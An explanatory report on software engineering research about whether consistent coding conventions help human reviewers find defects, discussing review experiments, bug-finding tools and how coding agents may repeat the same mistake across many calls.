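# Do consistent coding conventions help people catch defects in AI-written code?

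## What are coding conventions, and how are they supposed to help a reviewer?

Coding conventions are shared rules for how programmers lay out, name and structure their code. They exist to help people read the code later and do not by themselves change what a program does. For example, a function returns the same result whether it is indented by two spaces or four. One such reader is the code reviewer, a programmer other than the author who reads a change before it joins the rest of the code, partly to catch mistakes. Many programmers believe uniform code makes this job easier. That belief developed around code written by people, but a growing share of the code reviewers now see comes from AI systems.

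The short Python function below adds up the prices in a shopping basket, leaves out free gifts, and returns `None` (Python's marker for "no value") if an item has no price.

```python
def total_price(prices, basket):
    total = 0
    for item in basket:
        if item.startswith("gift_"):
            continue
        if item not in prices:
            return None
        total += prices[item]
    return total
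```

A programmer with other habits might write it like this.

```python
def calcTot( p,b ):
  t=0
  try:
    for x in b:
      if x[:5]!="gift_": t=t+p[x]
  except KeyError: return None
  return t
```

Both versions return the same answer when given the same list of item names and the same table of prices. They differ in four layers of convention.

The outermost layer is layout. *PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), the standard style guide for Python, recommends four spaces per indentation level, a space on each side of the equals sign in an assignment, and no spaces just inside brackets. `calcTot` breaks all three rules.

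PEP 8 calls for function names in lowercase with underscores between words, so `calcTot` breaks that rule too. `calc_tot` would follow the rule but still be less informative than `total_price`, and a rule on capitals can't make `p`, `b` and `t` any clearer.

Idiom is the choice between small constructs that do the same thing. The tidy version tests the start of a name with `startswith`, while `calcTot` cuts off the first five characters and compares them. van Rossum and colleagues prefer `startswith` as cleaner and less error-prone, and it is easy to see why: anyone checking `calcTot` has to count the characters in `gift_` to be sure that 5 is the right number. (It is.)

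Project-wide patterns are choices that help only when many files share them, such as how code handles errors. `total_price` checks that a price exists before looking it up, while `calcTot` looks it up regardless and catches the exception, the error signal that Python raises when the lookup fails. Some projects set one rule for everyone. Google bans exceptions throughout its own C++ code, according to Schwartz's *Style Guides and Rules*, a chapter of the company's book on software engineering. These patterns can't always be separated from what the code does. If a function raised an exception where it used to return `None`, it would behave differently for its callers, and the program as a whole would behave as before only if every caller changed too.

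Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, arrived at a similar classification by comparing 1,179 working code samples from language models with human solutions to the same tasks. They grouped the stylistic differences into 24 types under five headings: formatting, semantics (mainly names and comments), expressions and statements, control flow, and fault tolerance. The three annotators each had more than five years of Python experience, but their average disagreement rate was still 37.6% before they discussed the cases.

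### Rules, tools and pull requests

A style guide collects a project's or company's conventions. At Google these guides are binding, and Schwartz stresses that they cover far more than formatting. Formatters help apply the conventions by rewriting code into a fixed layout, and linters help by reporting code that breaks set rules. For most code at Google, the system rejects a submitted change if the formatter would alter anything in it. Schwartz also reports an informal estimate from 2018 that tools could verify roughly 90% of the rules in the company's C++ guide. The rest, such as the rule that names be "as descriptive as possible, within reason", require judgement. Some layers of convention are therefore easier to keep uniform than others. A formatter would fix the spacing in `calcTot`, for example, but would not change its names.

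On many shared projects, developers propose code changes in a pull request, which someone reviews before the changes are merged. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and writes comments. The author then revises the code until the reviewer approves it. Google follows a similar procedure in its own review tool and requires three kinds of approval. A colleague confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the language confirms that the code follows its style and best practices. In most reviews one person gives all three approvals, and so has to divide their attention between looking for defects and checking style.

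A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, describes an agent as usually a large language model running in a loop, where it can read and write files, execute commands and run tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. He expects agents to enforce conventions that ordinary linters cannot, including consistent naming and idiomatic use of a library, and would also have them do most of the reviewing. Agents submit work through the same pull requests as everyone else. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that researchers identify this work by traces such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review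 of any kind on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests.

### Consistent with what?

Consistency means making the same choices throughout a single change, a whole repository (the store that holds a project's files and their history), or code written over years by different authors. A change is consistent within itself if it names and formats things the same way throughout. It is consistent with the repository if it also matches the code around it. Code is consistent across time and authors if today's code follows the same choices as code from three years ago, no matter which person or AI tool wrote it.

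A change can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. Some older parts of Python's standard library use function names like `totalPrice`. If an agent adds a function called `total_price` to such a file, the change may be consistent within itself and follow the official style guide, but it doesn't match the surrounding code. van Rossum and colleagues give priority to the surrounding code. They say consistency within a project matters more than consistency with the guide, and consistency within one module or function matters most. Schwartz gives a similar order for Google, where the conventions of a file come before those of the team, the project and the codebase. Reviewers may struggle to apply this ranking because a diff shows the changed lines and only a little of the code around them. Someone new to the file may see nothing odd about `total_price`.

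Schwartz argues for consistency over time because engineers leave, newcomers arrive and projects merge, and shared conventions make those handovers easier. With agents, a handover can happen several times a day. An agent works in sessions, which are continuous runs whose working context disappears at the end unless something stores it. Many projects therefore keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which can list the conventions and which the agent reads at the start of each session. Author memory, meaning what the writer of the code still knows about why it looks the way it does, may not survive from one session to the next.

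Consistent style is also different from good style. Suppose an experiment gives half its readers `total_price` and the other half `calcTot`, and the `total_price` readers do better. That result is evidence for one style over the other, but not for uniformity, because each group read code in a single style throughout. Testing uniformity requires at least three groups: one reads a program entirely in style A, one entirely in style B, and one with the two mixed. If the mixed group does worse than both of the others, mixing itself does harm. If its results fall in between, the cause may just be the half written in the worse style.

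The distinction matters because advocates of conventions often claim that the benefit comes from uniformity. Schwartz writes that for indentation width or line length, the value lies in having one answer, whichever it is. *Broken Windows* (2024), a study of how code quality relates to developers' later behaviour, gives some reason to treat the two qualities separately. It measured style inconsistency on its own and found no strong link between it and deeper indentation, sparser comments, shorter names or more `goto` statements (jumps to another point in the code, which many programmers regard as bad practice). The study did not measure whether reviewers miss more defects in inconsistent files.

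### From tidy code to defects found

Google writes in its C++ style guide that a single style "lets us focus on other (more important) issues". In its account of code review the company applies the same thought to reviewers: an expert from another team who can count on consistent code is free to concentrate on whether it is correct and comprehensible. This is the considered experience of a very large engineering organisation, but it comes without a count of defects. Spelled out, the claim has four links:

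1. Authors follow the conventions.
2. Reading the code then takes less effort.
3. The reviewer spends the saved effort looking for faults.
4. The reviewer finds more functional defects.

A functional defect makes the program do the wrong thing. A maintainability defect, such as the name `calcTot`, makes code harder to understand or change but leaves its behaviour correct.

Conventions can fail to help a reviewer at any of these steps. A project may publish a style guide that half its contributors ignore. Authors may follow a rule that doesn't make code easier to read. For example, PEP 8 lets programmers use either single or double quotation marks as long as they are consistent, and that consistency may not help anyone read faster. A reviewer who saves ten minutes may approve the change and move on to other work instead of using the time to look for defects.

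The last link can fail even when a reviewer looks carefully. Suppose the shop also sells gift cards and stores them under names such as `gift_card_50`. Both the tidy and messy versions of the function then treat a gift card as a free gift and charge nothing for it, which is a serious functional defect. The clear names may give a reviewer more time to look for the defect, but spotting it requires knowing what the shop sells.

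Conventions can also reduce defects without helping the reviewer. Some rules in Google's guides exist to keep programmers away from error-prone constructs. PEP 8's preference for `startswith` over slicing works the same way, since an author who doesn't have to write the slice length can't get it wrong. A team that adopts such rules might ship fewer bugs though its reviewers are no better at spotting them. The reviewers might even find fewer defects than before, because there are fewer to find. A fall in bugs after a team adopts a style guide is therefore weak evidence for the four-link claim.

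### Finding more, or finding them sooner

Suppose an experimenter seeds (deliberately plants) ten defects in a program. One reviewer reads a version in mixed style and finds six defects in 60 minutes. An equally skilled reviewer reads a version in uniform style and finds six in 50 minutes. Both have a detection rate, the share of defects found, of 60%, but the second reviewer's detection speed is 7.2 defects an hour instead of 6. In both cases, four defects would still reach users. The second reviewer's detection rate would rise, to 70%, only if they used the spare ten minutes to find a seventh defect.

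Faster review is useful in itself because reviewers are busy and expensive. But a study that reports only faster review has not shown that people catch more defects.

Studies need to count false positives as well as detected defects. A false positive is a case in which a reviewer reports correct code as defective. A reviewer who flagged every line of the program would detect all ten defects, but the review would be useless. Style could plausibly affect false positives too. The `[:5]` in `calcTot` is correct, but code like it is often wrong, and a reviewer who miscounts will report it.

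Seeding defects makes the detection rate measurable, because the experimenter knows how many there are. In a live project nobody knows how many defects a change contained, so field studies have to count something else, such as review comments or bugs that users report later.

### What researchers have measured

Two words recur in this research, and many authors use them interchangeably. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics to separate them. Legibility is how easily a reader can pick out the elements of code, and it depends on visual features such as line breaks, spacing, indentation and the capitalisation of names. Readability is how easily a reader can understand the code, and it depends on constructs, idioms and meaningful names. On these definitions layout belongs to legibility and idiom to readability,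 while naming falls on both sides: going from `calcTot` to `calc_tot` changes legibility, and going from there to `total_price` changes readability. (Google's "readability" approval is a different thing, a sign-off on a language's style and best practices as a whole.)

Oliveira and colleagues then reviewed how researchers had tested such things on people. They narrowed 2,843 documents to 54 studies, all of which compared different ways of writing code that does the same job. They left out higher-level matters such as design, so their review covers little about project-wide patterns. They ran their search in September 2019.

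Of the 54 studies, 45 measured whether participants gave correct answers or carried out a task correctly, 30 collected opinions, and 27 measured time. Nine relied on opinion alone, which Oliveira and colleagues call a clear threat to validity. Opinions were collected more often in studies of legibility, where conventions are easiest to automate. 86% of the studies that dealt only with legibility used them, compared with 43% of those that dealt only with readability. Only ten of the 54 studies had participants find and fix bugs.

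The 45 studies that scored correctness provide limited evidence about finding defects, because they often tested whether participants could predict a program's output, answer questions about it or recall parts of it. The most common exercise, used in 25 studies, was tracing, in which the participant works through code by hand to determine its output. Tracing is part of a reviewer's job, but a participant could trace `total_price` correctly, report that a basket holding one gift card costs nothing, and score full marks without noticing that anything was wrong.

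## How well do human reviewers find defects, and what limits them?

In experiments, reviewers typically find between a third and three fifths of the defects planted in code. This is well below the figure that gave code review its early reputation, and it is the baseline that coding conventions would have to improve on.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

That early figure was 82%. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal procedure at IBM. A team of about four people (a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester) studied the material before meeting. At the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud while the team looked for errors. They recorded each error and left the repair for later. Fagan gave a pace of about 150 lines of code an hour for systems programs. He advised against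 sessions longer than two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

The 82% comes from a single COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another 8, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The 82% is therefore a share of the errors eventually found, and the program may have contained more. The figure also combines design and code inspections, and there was no control group. Fagan counted an error only if it caused a malfunction or kept the program from meeting its specification, so a poorly chosen name would not have qualified.

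Few teams work this way now. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) report in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* that several studies found the meetings did not help people find more defects, and that the fixed procedure suited few modern teams. Pull request review replaced that procedure, and a reviewer now usually reads the change alone, at a time of their choosing. Davila and Nunes (2021) surveyed 139 papers on this practice in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* and describe it as flexible, with no strict guidelines. Beller and colleagues looked at more than 30 mature open-source projects that claimed to review every change, and found that only two did.

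### What share do reviewers find today?

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to an open-source text editor. The changes contained 22 functional defects, most of which the researchers had seeded. Participants knew to look only for functional defects and had no time limit. They found 59% of the defects in the small change (31 lines) and 35% of those in the two larger changes (233 and 490 lines).

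In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants, mostly software developers, a Java change spread over five short files. The researchers did not tell them that it contained two functional defects. Of the participants, 52 found the first defect, 50 found the second and 30 found neither, for an overall detection rate of 48%.

A reader could spot either defect without leaving the function it was in, but about half of the participants missed each one. One was in a function that sets customers' discounts. According to the comment above it, membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. The other was a missing `break`, the statement that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program worked out the shipping cost for the UK and then doubled it. The true detection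 rate may be lower, since Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent under ten minutes on the review.

A third experiment found a similar rate for a different mix of problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review small programs containing injected issues. Without help, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues. Most of these were maintainability defects, so the result is weaker evidence about functional defects.

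These percentages depend on how the experiments were set up. Participants read unfamiliar code that had more defects than usual, and they could not question its author. The experimenters also chose how hard the defects were to find. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Most findings concern maintainability

Most of the defects people report in ordinary reviews are maintainability defects, which Fagan would not have counted as errors. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% were of this type.

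That share depends on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, but they note that other researchers count only faults, or only faults that make the program fail. An earlier study they discuss, by Siy and Votta, also included false positives in its findings. Of those findings, 18% were functional defects, 60% were maintainability defects and 22% were not defects. Without the false positives, the functional share is 23%, close to Mäntylä and Lassenius's figure.

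Beller and colleagues found the same ratio with a different method. They classified more than 1,400 changes that authors made to code during review in two open-source projects, rather than what reviewers wrote. Again, about 75% concerned maintainability. Changes to code comments made up 20% of all changes, and changes to identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) made up 10%. Counting changes avoids including review comments that authors discarded, which were between 7% and 35% of the total.

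Maintainability findings are useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 36% longer to fix errors in the more poorly structured of two versions of a system that did the same job. But these findings make it hard to test whether conventions help reviewers catch functional defects. Suppose reviewers of a project report 20 problems a week, five of them functional. The project then adopts a formatter and a linter, which remove eight of the maintainability problems before anyone sees them. The functional share of the findings rises from 25% to 42%, though the reviewers catch no more bugs than before. The total could also mislead if reviewers used the time they saved to suggest better names, which would add findings without catching more bugs.

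Authors usually test code before they submit it, which removes some functional defects but leaves poor names and clumsy structure in place. Reviewers may report more maintainability defects than functional ones because the code they receive contains more of them. So the 75% figure also doesn't show that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects.

### What changes the detection rate

The same experiments show how far detection moves when the reviewer's circumstances change. A claim about style can be held against these differences.

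| What varied | What reviewers had to find | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Swapped arguments | 76% in the small change, 32–40% in a large one | Baum and colleagues |
| Position of the file | Wrong boundary in the discount rule | 61% when first, 36% when last | Fregnan and colleagues |
| Position of the file | Missing `break` | 52% when first, 43% when last (not statistically significant) | Fregnan and colleagues |
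| Help from an AI-written review | Injected issues, mostly maintainability | Median of 50% with or without it | Tufano and colleagues |

The size of the change makes the largest difference to detection. To compare sizes, Baum and colleagues put one swapped-argument defect in the small change and two in one of the large changes. In this kind of defect, a function call passes values in the wrong order, such as `move(to, from)` where the function expects `move(from, to)`. Tiredness probably explains little of the drop in detection from the small change to the large one. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but detection in the large change was about as poor when it came second as when it came third.

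Large changes may overload reviewers, or reviewers may just read them less carefully. Overload should most affect people with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of that. Participants did read quickly, spending an average of 24 minutes on the 490-line change. That is over 1,200 lines an hour, eight times Fagan's pace. Much of the change was code that had only moved, so some skimming was reasonable.

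Working memory did matter for one kind of defect, which Baum and colleagues call delocalized. To notice swapped arguments, for example, a reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition, which may be in another file. Among the 45 participants who took a memory test, the rank correlation between their score and the number of delocalized defects they found was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For all other defects it was −0.01. People still miss off-by-one mistakes that are visible in a single line, even though noticing them seems to require little working memory.

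Time spent reviewing was the strongest predictor of how many defects a participant found. In Baum and colleagues' regression, each extra minute was associated with 0.068 more defects found, or about one more for every 15 minutes. The third link in the case for conventions is that reviewers spend the effort they save looking for defects. If tidier code saved ten minutes and reviewers spent all ten searching, the regression predicts they would find roughly 0.7 more of the 22 defects, raising the detection rate by about three percentage points. This may be an overestimate, because conscientious people may both take longer and find more.

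### First files, last files

Review tools such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews. To test whether file order affects which defects reviewers catch, Fregnan and colleagues showed one group a discount file first and a shipping file last, and reversed the order for the other group.

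The odds of finding the discount defect (the number of participants who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower when its file came last. This corresponds to the fall from 61% to 36% in the table. The phi coefficient, which measures association between two yes-or-no variables, was 0.247, which Fregnan and colleagues describe as close to moderate. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

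When Fregnan and colleagues later asked participants whether file position had influenced their results, 73% said no for the discount defect and 76% said no for the missing `break`. Developers' opinions about what helps them review, including opinions about tidy code, are therefore weak evidence.

Detection of the missing `break` moved in the same direction, by nine percentage points, but with about 50 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Style may well have effects of about this size. An experimenter would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 50% to 60% in the detection of a single defect. Having each person look for several defects reduces the number of reviewers needed, but a small experiment that finds no effect of style does not rule out a useful one.

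Baum and colleagues reordered the parts of a code change so that related parts were together. The median participant found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but results varied so much between people that the difference could be chance. Better ordering might make reviewers faster, but the experiment was too small to tell.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the effect of file position in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Among files that developers later changed again, the next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of those in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Across all positions, the files that later needed a fix sat only 0.044 standard deviations further down the list, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect.

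This is much weaker than the experimental result, which may be partly due to how bugs were measured. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' descriptions of their changes. A later fix may also be unrelated to anything the earlier reviewer could have seen. By this measure, well over half of the files were buggy, so a real effect of position could easily go undetected.

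Pull requests of about ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, and those of two or three files had one of the highest. This rate depends on both how many defects a change contained and how many the reviewer missed, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Baum and colleagues' experiment, which held the number of defects fixed and is the better guide to detection. Rahman and colleagues' count of review comments fits the idea that reviewers spread their attention thinly over large changes. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request.

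### When a tool points at the problems

Tufano and colleagues tested more direct help by giving participants in some reviews a starting list of comments from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The list already covered 42% of the injected issues on average, so a reviewer who kept those and found half of the rest would have reached about 70%. The median share found stayed at 50%. Participants kept 89% of the model's findings but mostly stayed near the lines it had commented on, and found few other injected issues themselves. They reported more problems in total, 11.8 per review against 7.7 without help, but the additional ones were mostly of low severity, and the help saved them no time.

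Current models would find more issues than GPT-4. Tufano and colleagues anticipated this by giving participants in another set of reviews a list of every injected issue, presented as a tool's output. Participants usually kept the whole list, so the detection rate was close to 100%. They still took about as long as people without help because they had to check each comment against the code. GPT-4's weaker list seems to have changed where people looked without making them search harder.

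### Do better reviews lead to fewer bugs?

Field studies disagree on how much review protects users from defects. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues) cites a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) also cites research in which components with a higher share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release.

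*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a well-known study of whether measures such as the number of reviewers, the length of discussion and the number of rushed reviews explain the number of defects after release. It used the study's original data, from the software toolkit Qt, and then applied the same method to Google Chrome. Statistical models without these measures fitted the data as well or better. A component's earlier defects, its size and who had written it were more informative.

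Those measures describe how much reviewing took place, not how many defects the reviewers caught, so the result doesn't show that review is useless. It does suggest that counting defects after release is an insensitive way to study reviewers. If differences in the amount of review barely show up in such data, a modest gain in detection from consistent style would be even harder to see.

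## Why might consistency help a reviewer, and why might it hurt?

Consistent code could help a reviewer because it matches what experienced programmers expect, so they understand it with less effort, and because a line that breaks the pattern is easier to see. It could also hurt, because people read repeated code less closely. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly by measuring comprehension, eye movements or the output of bug-finding software. Few studies counted the defects that reviewers caught. If an AI model makes the same mistake everywhere, the mistake becomes part of the pattern, and consistency doesn't make it easier to see.

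### Code that looks the way experts expect

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed that experienced programmers draw on two kinds of knowledge rather than working out every line from scratch. Programming plans are stock code fragments for common tasks, such as setting a total to zero and adding to it in a loop. Rules of discourse are conventions for fitting plans together into a program, such as giving a variable a name that matches its purpose.

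In one experiment, novices and experts tried to fill in a missing line in short programs without being told what each program was for. Some programs followed coding conventions, while others broke them but still worked. The experts lost much of their advantage over the novices when the code broke the conventions.

The Python fragment below shows how that can happen. The reader has to supply the missing comparison.

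```python
highest = 999999
for price in prices:
    if price ___ highest:
        highest = price
```

The starting value of 999999 makes sense only if the loop finds the lowest price, so the answer is `<`. But the name `highest` suggests the familiar plan for finding a maximum, so an experienced programmer may write `>` out of habit. A novice without that habit has to work through the loop and may do no worse than the expert.

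This supports familiar conventions rather than consistency alone. A repository that always called its lowest price `highest` would be consistent but would mislead new reviewers. They could eventually learn this convention, but it would save them no effort until they did.

Filling a gap in code is also a different task from finding a defect. If a program contains `<` where the usual plan calls for `>`, an expert might notice the error at once, or might recognise the plan and move on without checking the symbol. The second outcome may be common, since about half of Fregnan and colleagues' participants overlooked the missing `break`, a standard part of a familiar construct.

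### The fortieth call

Suppose a shop's code calls `total_price` in 40 places. The function returns `None` when a price is missing, and 39 of the calls look like this.

```python
total = total_price(prices, basket)
if total is None:
    return show_error("Price missing")
charge(customer, total)
```

The fortieth call leaves out the check.

```python
total = total_price(prices, basket)
charge(customer, total)
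```

A reviewer who sees the fortieth call next to the others can suspect a functional defect without knowing anything about `total_price`, because the other calls are evidence that the result is sometimes `None`.

A missing check is stronger evidence of a mistake when the surrounding code follows a uniform style. Suppose the 39 correct calls handled a missing price in five different ways, some testing for `None`, some using a helper function and some leaving the problem to later code. A call with no visible check might then be a mistake, or it might be a sixth way of doing the same thing. Mixed styles could also hide other faults. A check written as `if not total` would reject a basket of free gifts, because Python treats a total of 0 as false, and it would not stand out among five other variants.

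Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, built bug-finding software on this reasoning. Large projects such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) have many rules that nobody has written down, so the software inferred the rules from what most of the code did. To find missing checks, it began by assuming that every function could fail. It then counted how often callers checked each function's result, and ranked the unchecked calls from most to least suspicious with a standard statistic:

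```text
z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)
```

Here *n* is the number of calls to a function and *e* is the number that check the result. Engler and colleagues used 0.9 as the baseline share of checked calls. A missing check is more suspicious when *z* is higher.

| Calls that check the result | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 39 of 40 | 1.6 |
| 36 of 40 | 0 |
| 20 of 40 | −8.4 |
| 1 of 40 | −18.4 |
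| 0 of 40 | −19.0 |

A call that omits a check is much more suspicious if it is one in 1,000 than if it is one in 40, because there is more evidence that the check is required. When half the calls omit the check, it is probably optional, so the score is far below zero.

In the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, this method found 195 real bugs and produced 37 false positives. These numbers don't give a detection rate, because Engler and colleagues stopped working down each ranked list when it produced too many false positives, and nobody knew how many bugs remained.

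They also found a real case much like the fortieth call. Linux has many functions that accept data from a user's program for different devices. The program supplies a memory address, which 55 of these functions correctly treated as unsafe. Two others used the address directly, which was a security hole.

Conventions made the software more accurate. It prioritised pairs of functions with words such as "lock" and "unlock" in their names, and it recognised code that broke a safety rule on purpose by the variable names that kernel programmers shared. Device drivers, by contrast, followed no discernible convention for marking unsafe addresses, and Engler and colleagues found sorting the addresses by hand mystifying. In a separate check of 295 calls, the software reported five real errors, and unusual coding styles caused it to report six false positives. So uneven style can lead a program, at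 least, to flag correct code as wrong.

This software compared calls across the whole kernel, but a human reviewer's diff may contain only one call out of 40. Consistency across the repository then helps only if the reviewer already knows the other 39 or searches for them.

People also write code differently for harmless reasons. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that two developers are unlikely to choose the same name for the same thing. An unusual name in code by many authors is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. A convention that removes some of this variety should make the remaining differences better evidence of mistakes.

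### Buggy lines are less predictable

Ray and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, found a broader version of the same pattern. They used a statistical language model, a much simpler relative of today's AI models, to estimate how likely each piece of code was given the code before it. Entropy measures how surprising the code is by these estimates. A symbol with a 1 in 2 chance of coming next carries 1 bit of surprise, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance carries about 10 bits.

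They applied the model to 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. Buggy code tended to have higher entropy than other code, and its entropy fell when developers fixed it. For the same inspection effort, checking the most surprising lines first found about as many bugs as following the warnings of PMD or FindBugs, two well-known bug-finding tools.

Many surprising lines are correct. A project may need an unusual calculation, or a programmer may have unusual habits. A uniform style should reduce the surprises that come from habit, so more of the remaining ones come from real differences in what the code does. This is an inference, because Ray and colleagues compared buggy code with fixed code and did not vary how consistent the style was.

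### Reading less of what repeats

A reviewer can notice a fault only if they are still reading when they reach it. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on what Jbara and Feitelson call regular code, which repeats the same structure several times in a row. Regular code is much more uniform than a style guide requires, but consistent code often looks like this when a program does several similar jobs.

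In *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension*, Jbara and Feitelson (2014) gave each of 64 students one of three versions of a function that finds the most frequent digits in a number. The regular version had 125 lines, with a similar block for each digit. The second had 29 lines and stored the counts in an array, and the third had 48 lines and sorted the digits first. After studying a correct version, the students received a copy with eight planted bugs and had to find and fix them without knowing how many there were.

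| Version | Lines | Average share of bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 125 | 37.5% | 8.9 minutes |
| Array | 29 | 35.9% | 8.1 minutes |
| Sort | 48 | 10.5% | 8.7 minutes |

Students did about as well with the regular version as with the array version, although it was more than four times as long. The repetition apparently meant that the extra lines took little effort to read. But the three versions solve the problem in different ways, so students may have done poorly with the sorting version because its method was confusing, not because it lacked repetition. The experiment therefore shows that long, repetitive code need not lower the detection rate, but not that regularity raises it.

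In *How programmers read regular code*, Jbara and Feitelson tracked the eyes of 18 students and two faculty members as they worked out what a program did. Eleven of the 20 read a regular version. In a program with eight similar blocks, readers spent about 20% of their time on the blocks reading the first one and about 4% reading the last. In a program with four blocks, the share fell from 44% to 12%. Based on fitted curves, each block received roughly 22% less time than the one before it in the eight-block program and 33% less in the four-block program.

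In the eight-block program, readers slowed down again when they reached the different code after the last block, so they were not just losing interest as they moved down the page. One participant said they would have put more effort into the later blocks if those blocks had been different.

Spending less time on later blocks that look like the first is sensible for someone trying to understand a program. People who read regular versions scored 80 out of 100 on average when they described what the program did, against 56 for the others, though nearly all of the difference came from one of the two programs. A reviewer has a harder job, because they can safely spend less time on the later blocks only if those blocks really do repeat the first, and a single wrong symbol barely changes how a block looks.

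Neither experiment tests this danger directly. The eye-tracking study had no planted faults. The 2014 experiment did, but the two faults that Jbara and Feitelson link to a particular digit were in the code for 0 and 2, so they would not show whether readers were skimming by the time they reached 8 or 9.

### Mistakes in the last line

Real projects contain mistakes at the end of short runs of similar lines. In this example from the game server TrinityCore, the last line should add `other.z`.

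```cpp
x += other.x;
y += other.y;
z += other.y;
```

Beller, Zaidman and colleagues, in *The Last Line Effect Explained*, used a bug-finding tool to collect 263 faulty runs of this kind from open-source projects. Of the 158 that covered several lines, 74% had a mistake in the last line. The second line was wrong in 66 of the 74 two-line runs, compared with the half expected by chance.

The main explanation Beller, Zaidman and colleagues propose is that the code's author loses focus before finishing a routine task. This can't be separated from poor reviewing in their data, which include only mistakes that got into the projects' code. Of the six programmers they interviewed, one had written a condition that tested for a microphone twice, when the second test should have been for audio, and pointed out that the reviewer had missed it too. Another said he saw or made slips like this about ten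 times a day. He estimated that the author or the compiler catches nine of them and other reviewers or tests usually catch the tenth, but about once a month one reaches users.

Repetition may not be the only reason these mistakes survived. Every sampled mistake was in a change larger than its project's median. One change in Chromium, for example, was 1,220 lines long, while the median there was 43. Baum and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers would have missed more defects in changes of that size even without the repetition.

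Consistency could both help and hurt a reviewer's chances of noticing that the fortieth call lacks a check. The missing check is easy to spot if the reviewer searches for `total_price` and sees all 40 calls in one list. But a reviewer who scrolls through 40 nearly identical passages in order may be skimming long before the last one. Software that compares the calls doesn't lose attention this way, which is one reason to be careful about applying Engler and colleagues' results to people.

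### When all 40 calls are wrong

A departure from the pattern is a useful warning only if most instances are right and mistakes are largely independent, so that an error in one place doesn't make the same error likely everywhere else. Engler and colleagues state the first premise: "Programmers are usually right."

Now suppose a coding agent wrote all 40 calls and left out the check every time, so no call stands out. The statistic is −19.0, the lowest possible score for 40 calls, so the software would put these omissions at the bottom of its list. A person who read 40 tidy, identical calls could reasonably conclude that `total_price` always returns a number.

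The problem gets worse if a person then corrects one of the calls, because the correct call now breaks the pattern. Engler and colleagues also used their method in reverse, treating a check that almost nobody else makes as a sign that its author has misunderstood the function. That inference was often right in the kernel, but in the shop's code it would make the only correct call look suspect. A reviewer who cared about consistency might even ask the author to remove the check.

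An author with a low error rate can still make mistakes that don't stand out against a correct majority. Imagine two authors who each leave out the check 2.5% of the time. The first decides separately at each call, so a project with 40 calls has one omission on average, and there is practically no chance that more than half of the calls are wrong. The second decides once per project and does the same thing at every call. This author makes no mistakes in 97.5% of projects, but in the other 2.5% all 40 calls are wrong, so a reviewer has no correct calls in the project to compare them with.

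Human programmers fall between the two because they copy code. Engler and colleagues found one faulty fragment in 20 places in Linux, and the same failure to release a lock in five device drivers. But hundreds or thousands of developers had shaped the kernel's unwritten rules, so a copied mistake was usually still less common than the correct code.

A coding agent may repeat one mistake across many calls. Within a session, its earlier calls are in its context when it writes a new one, so it is likely to reuse the same pattern. Separate sessions with the same model may also go wrong in the same way because they share the same training. This argument is based on how such models work and doesn't establish how often agents repeat a mistake. Still, it means that 40 matching calls from one model are much weaker evidence of a rule than 40 matching calls from 40 people.

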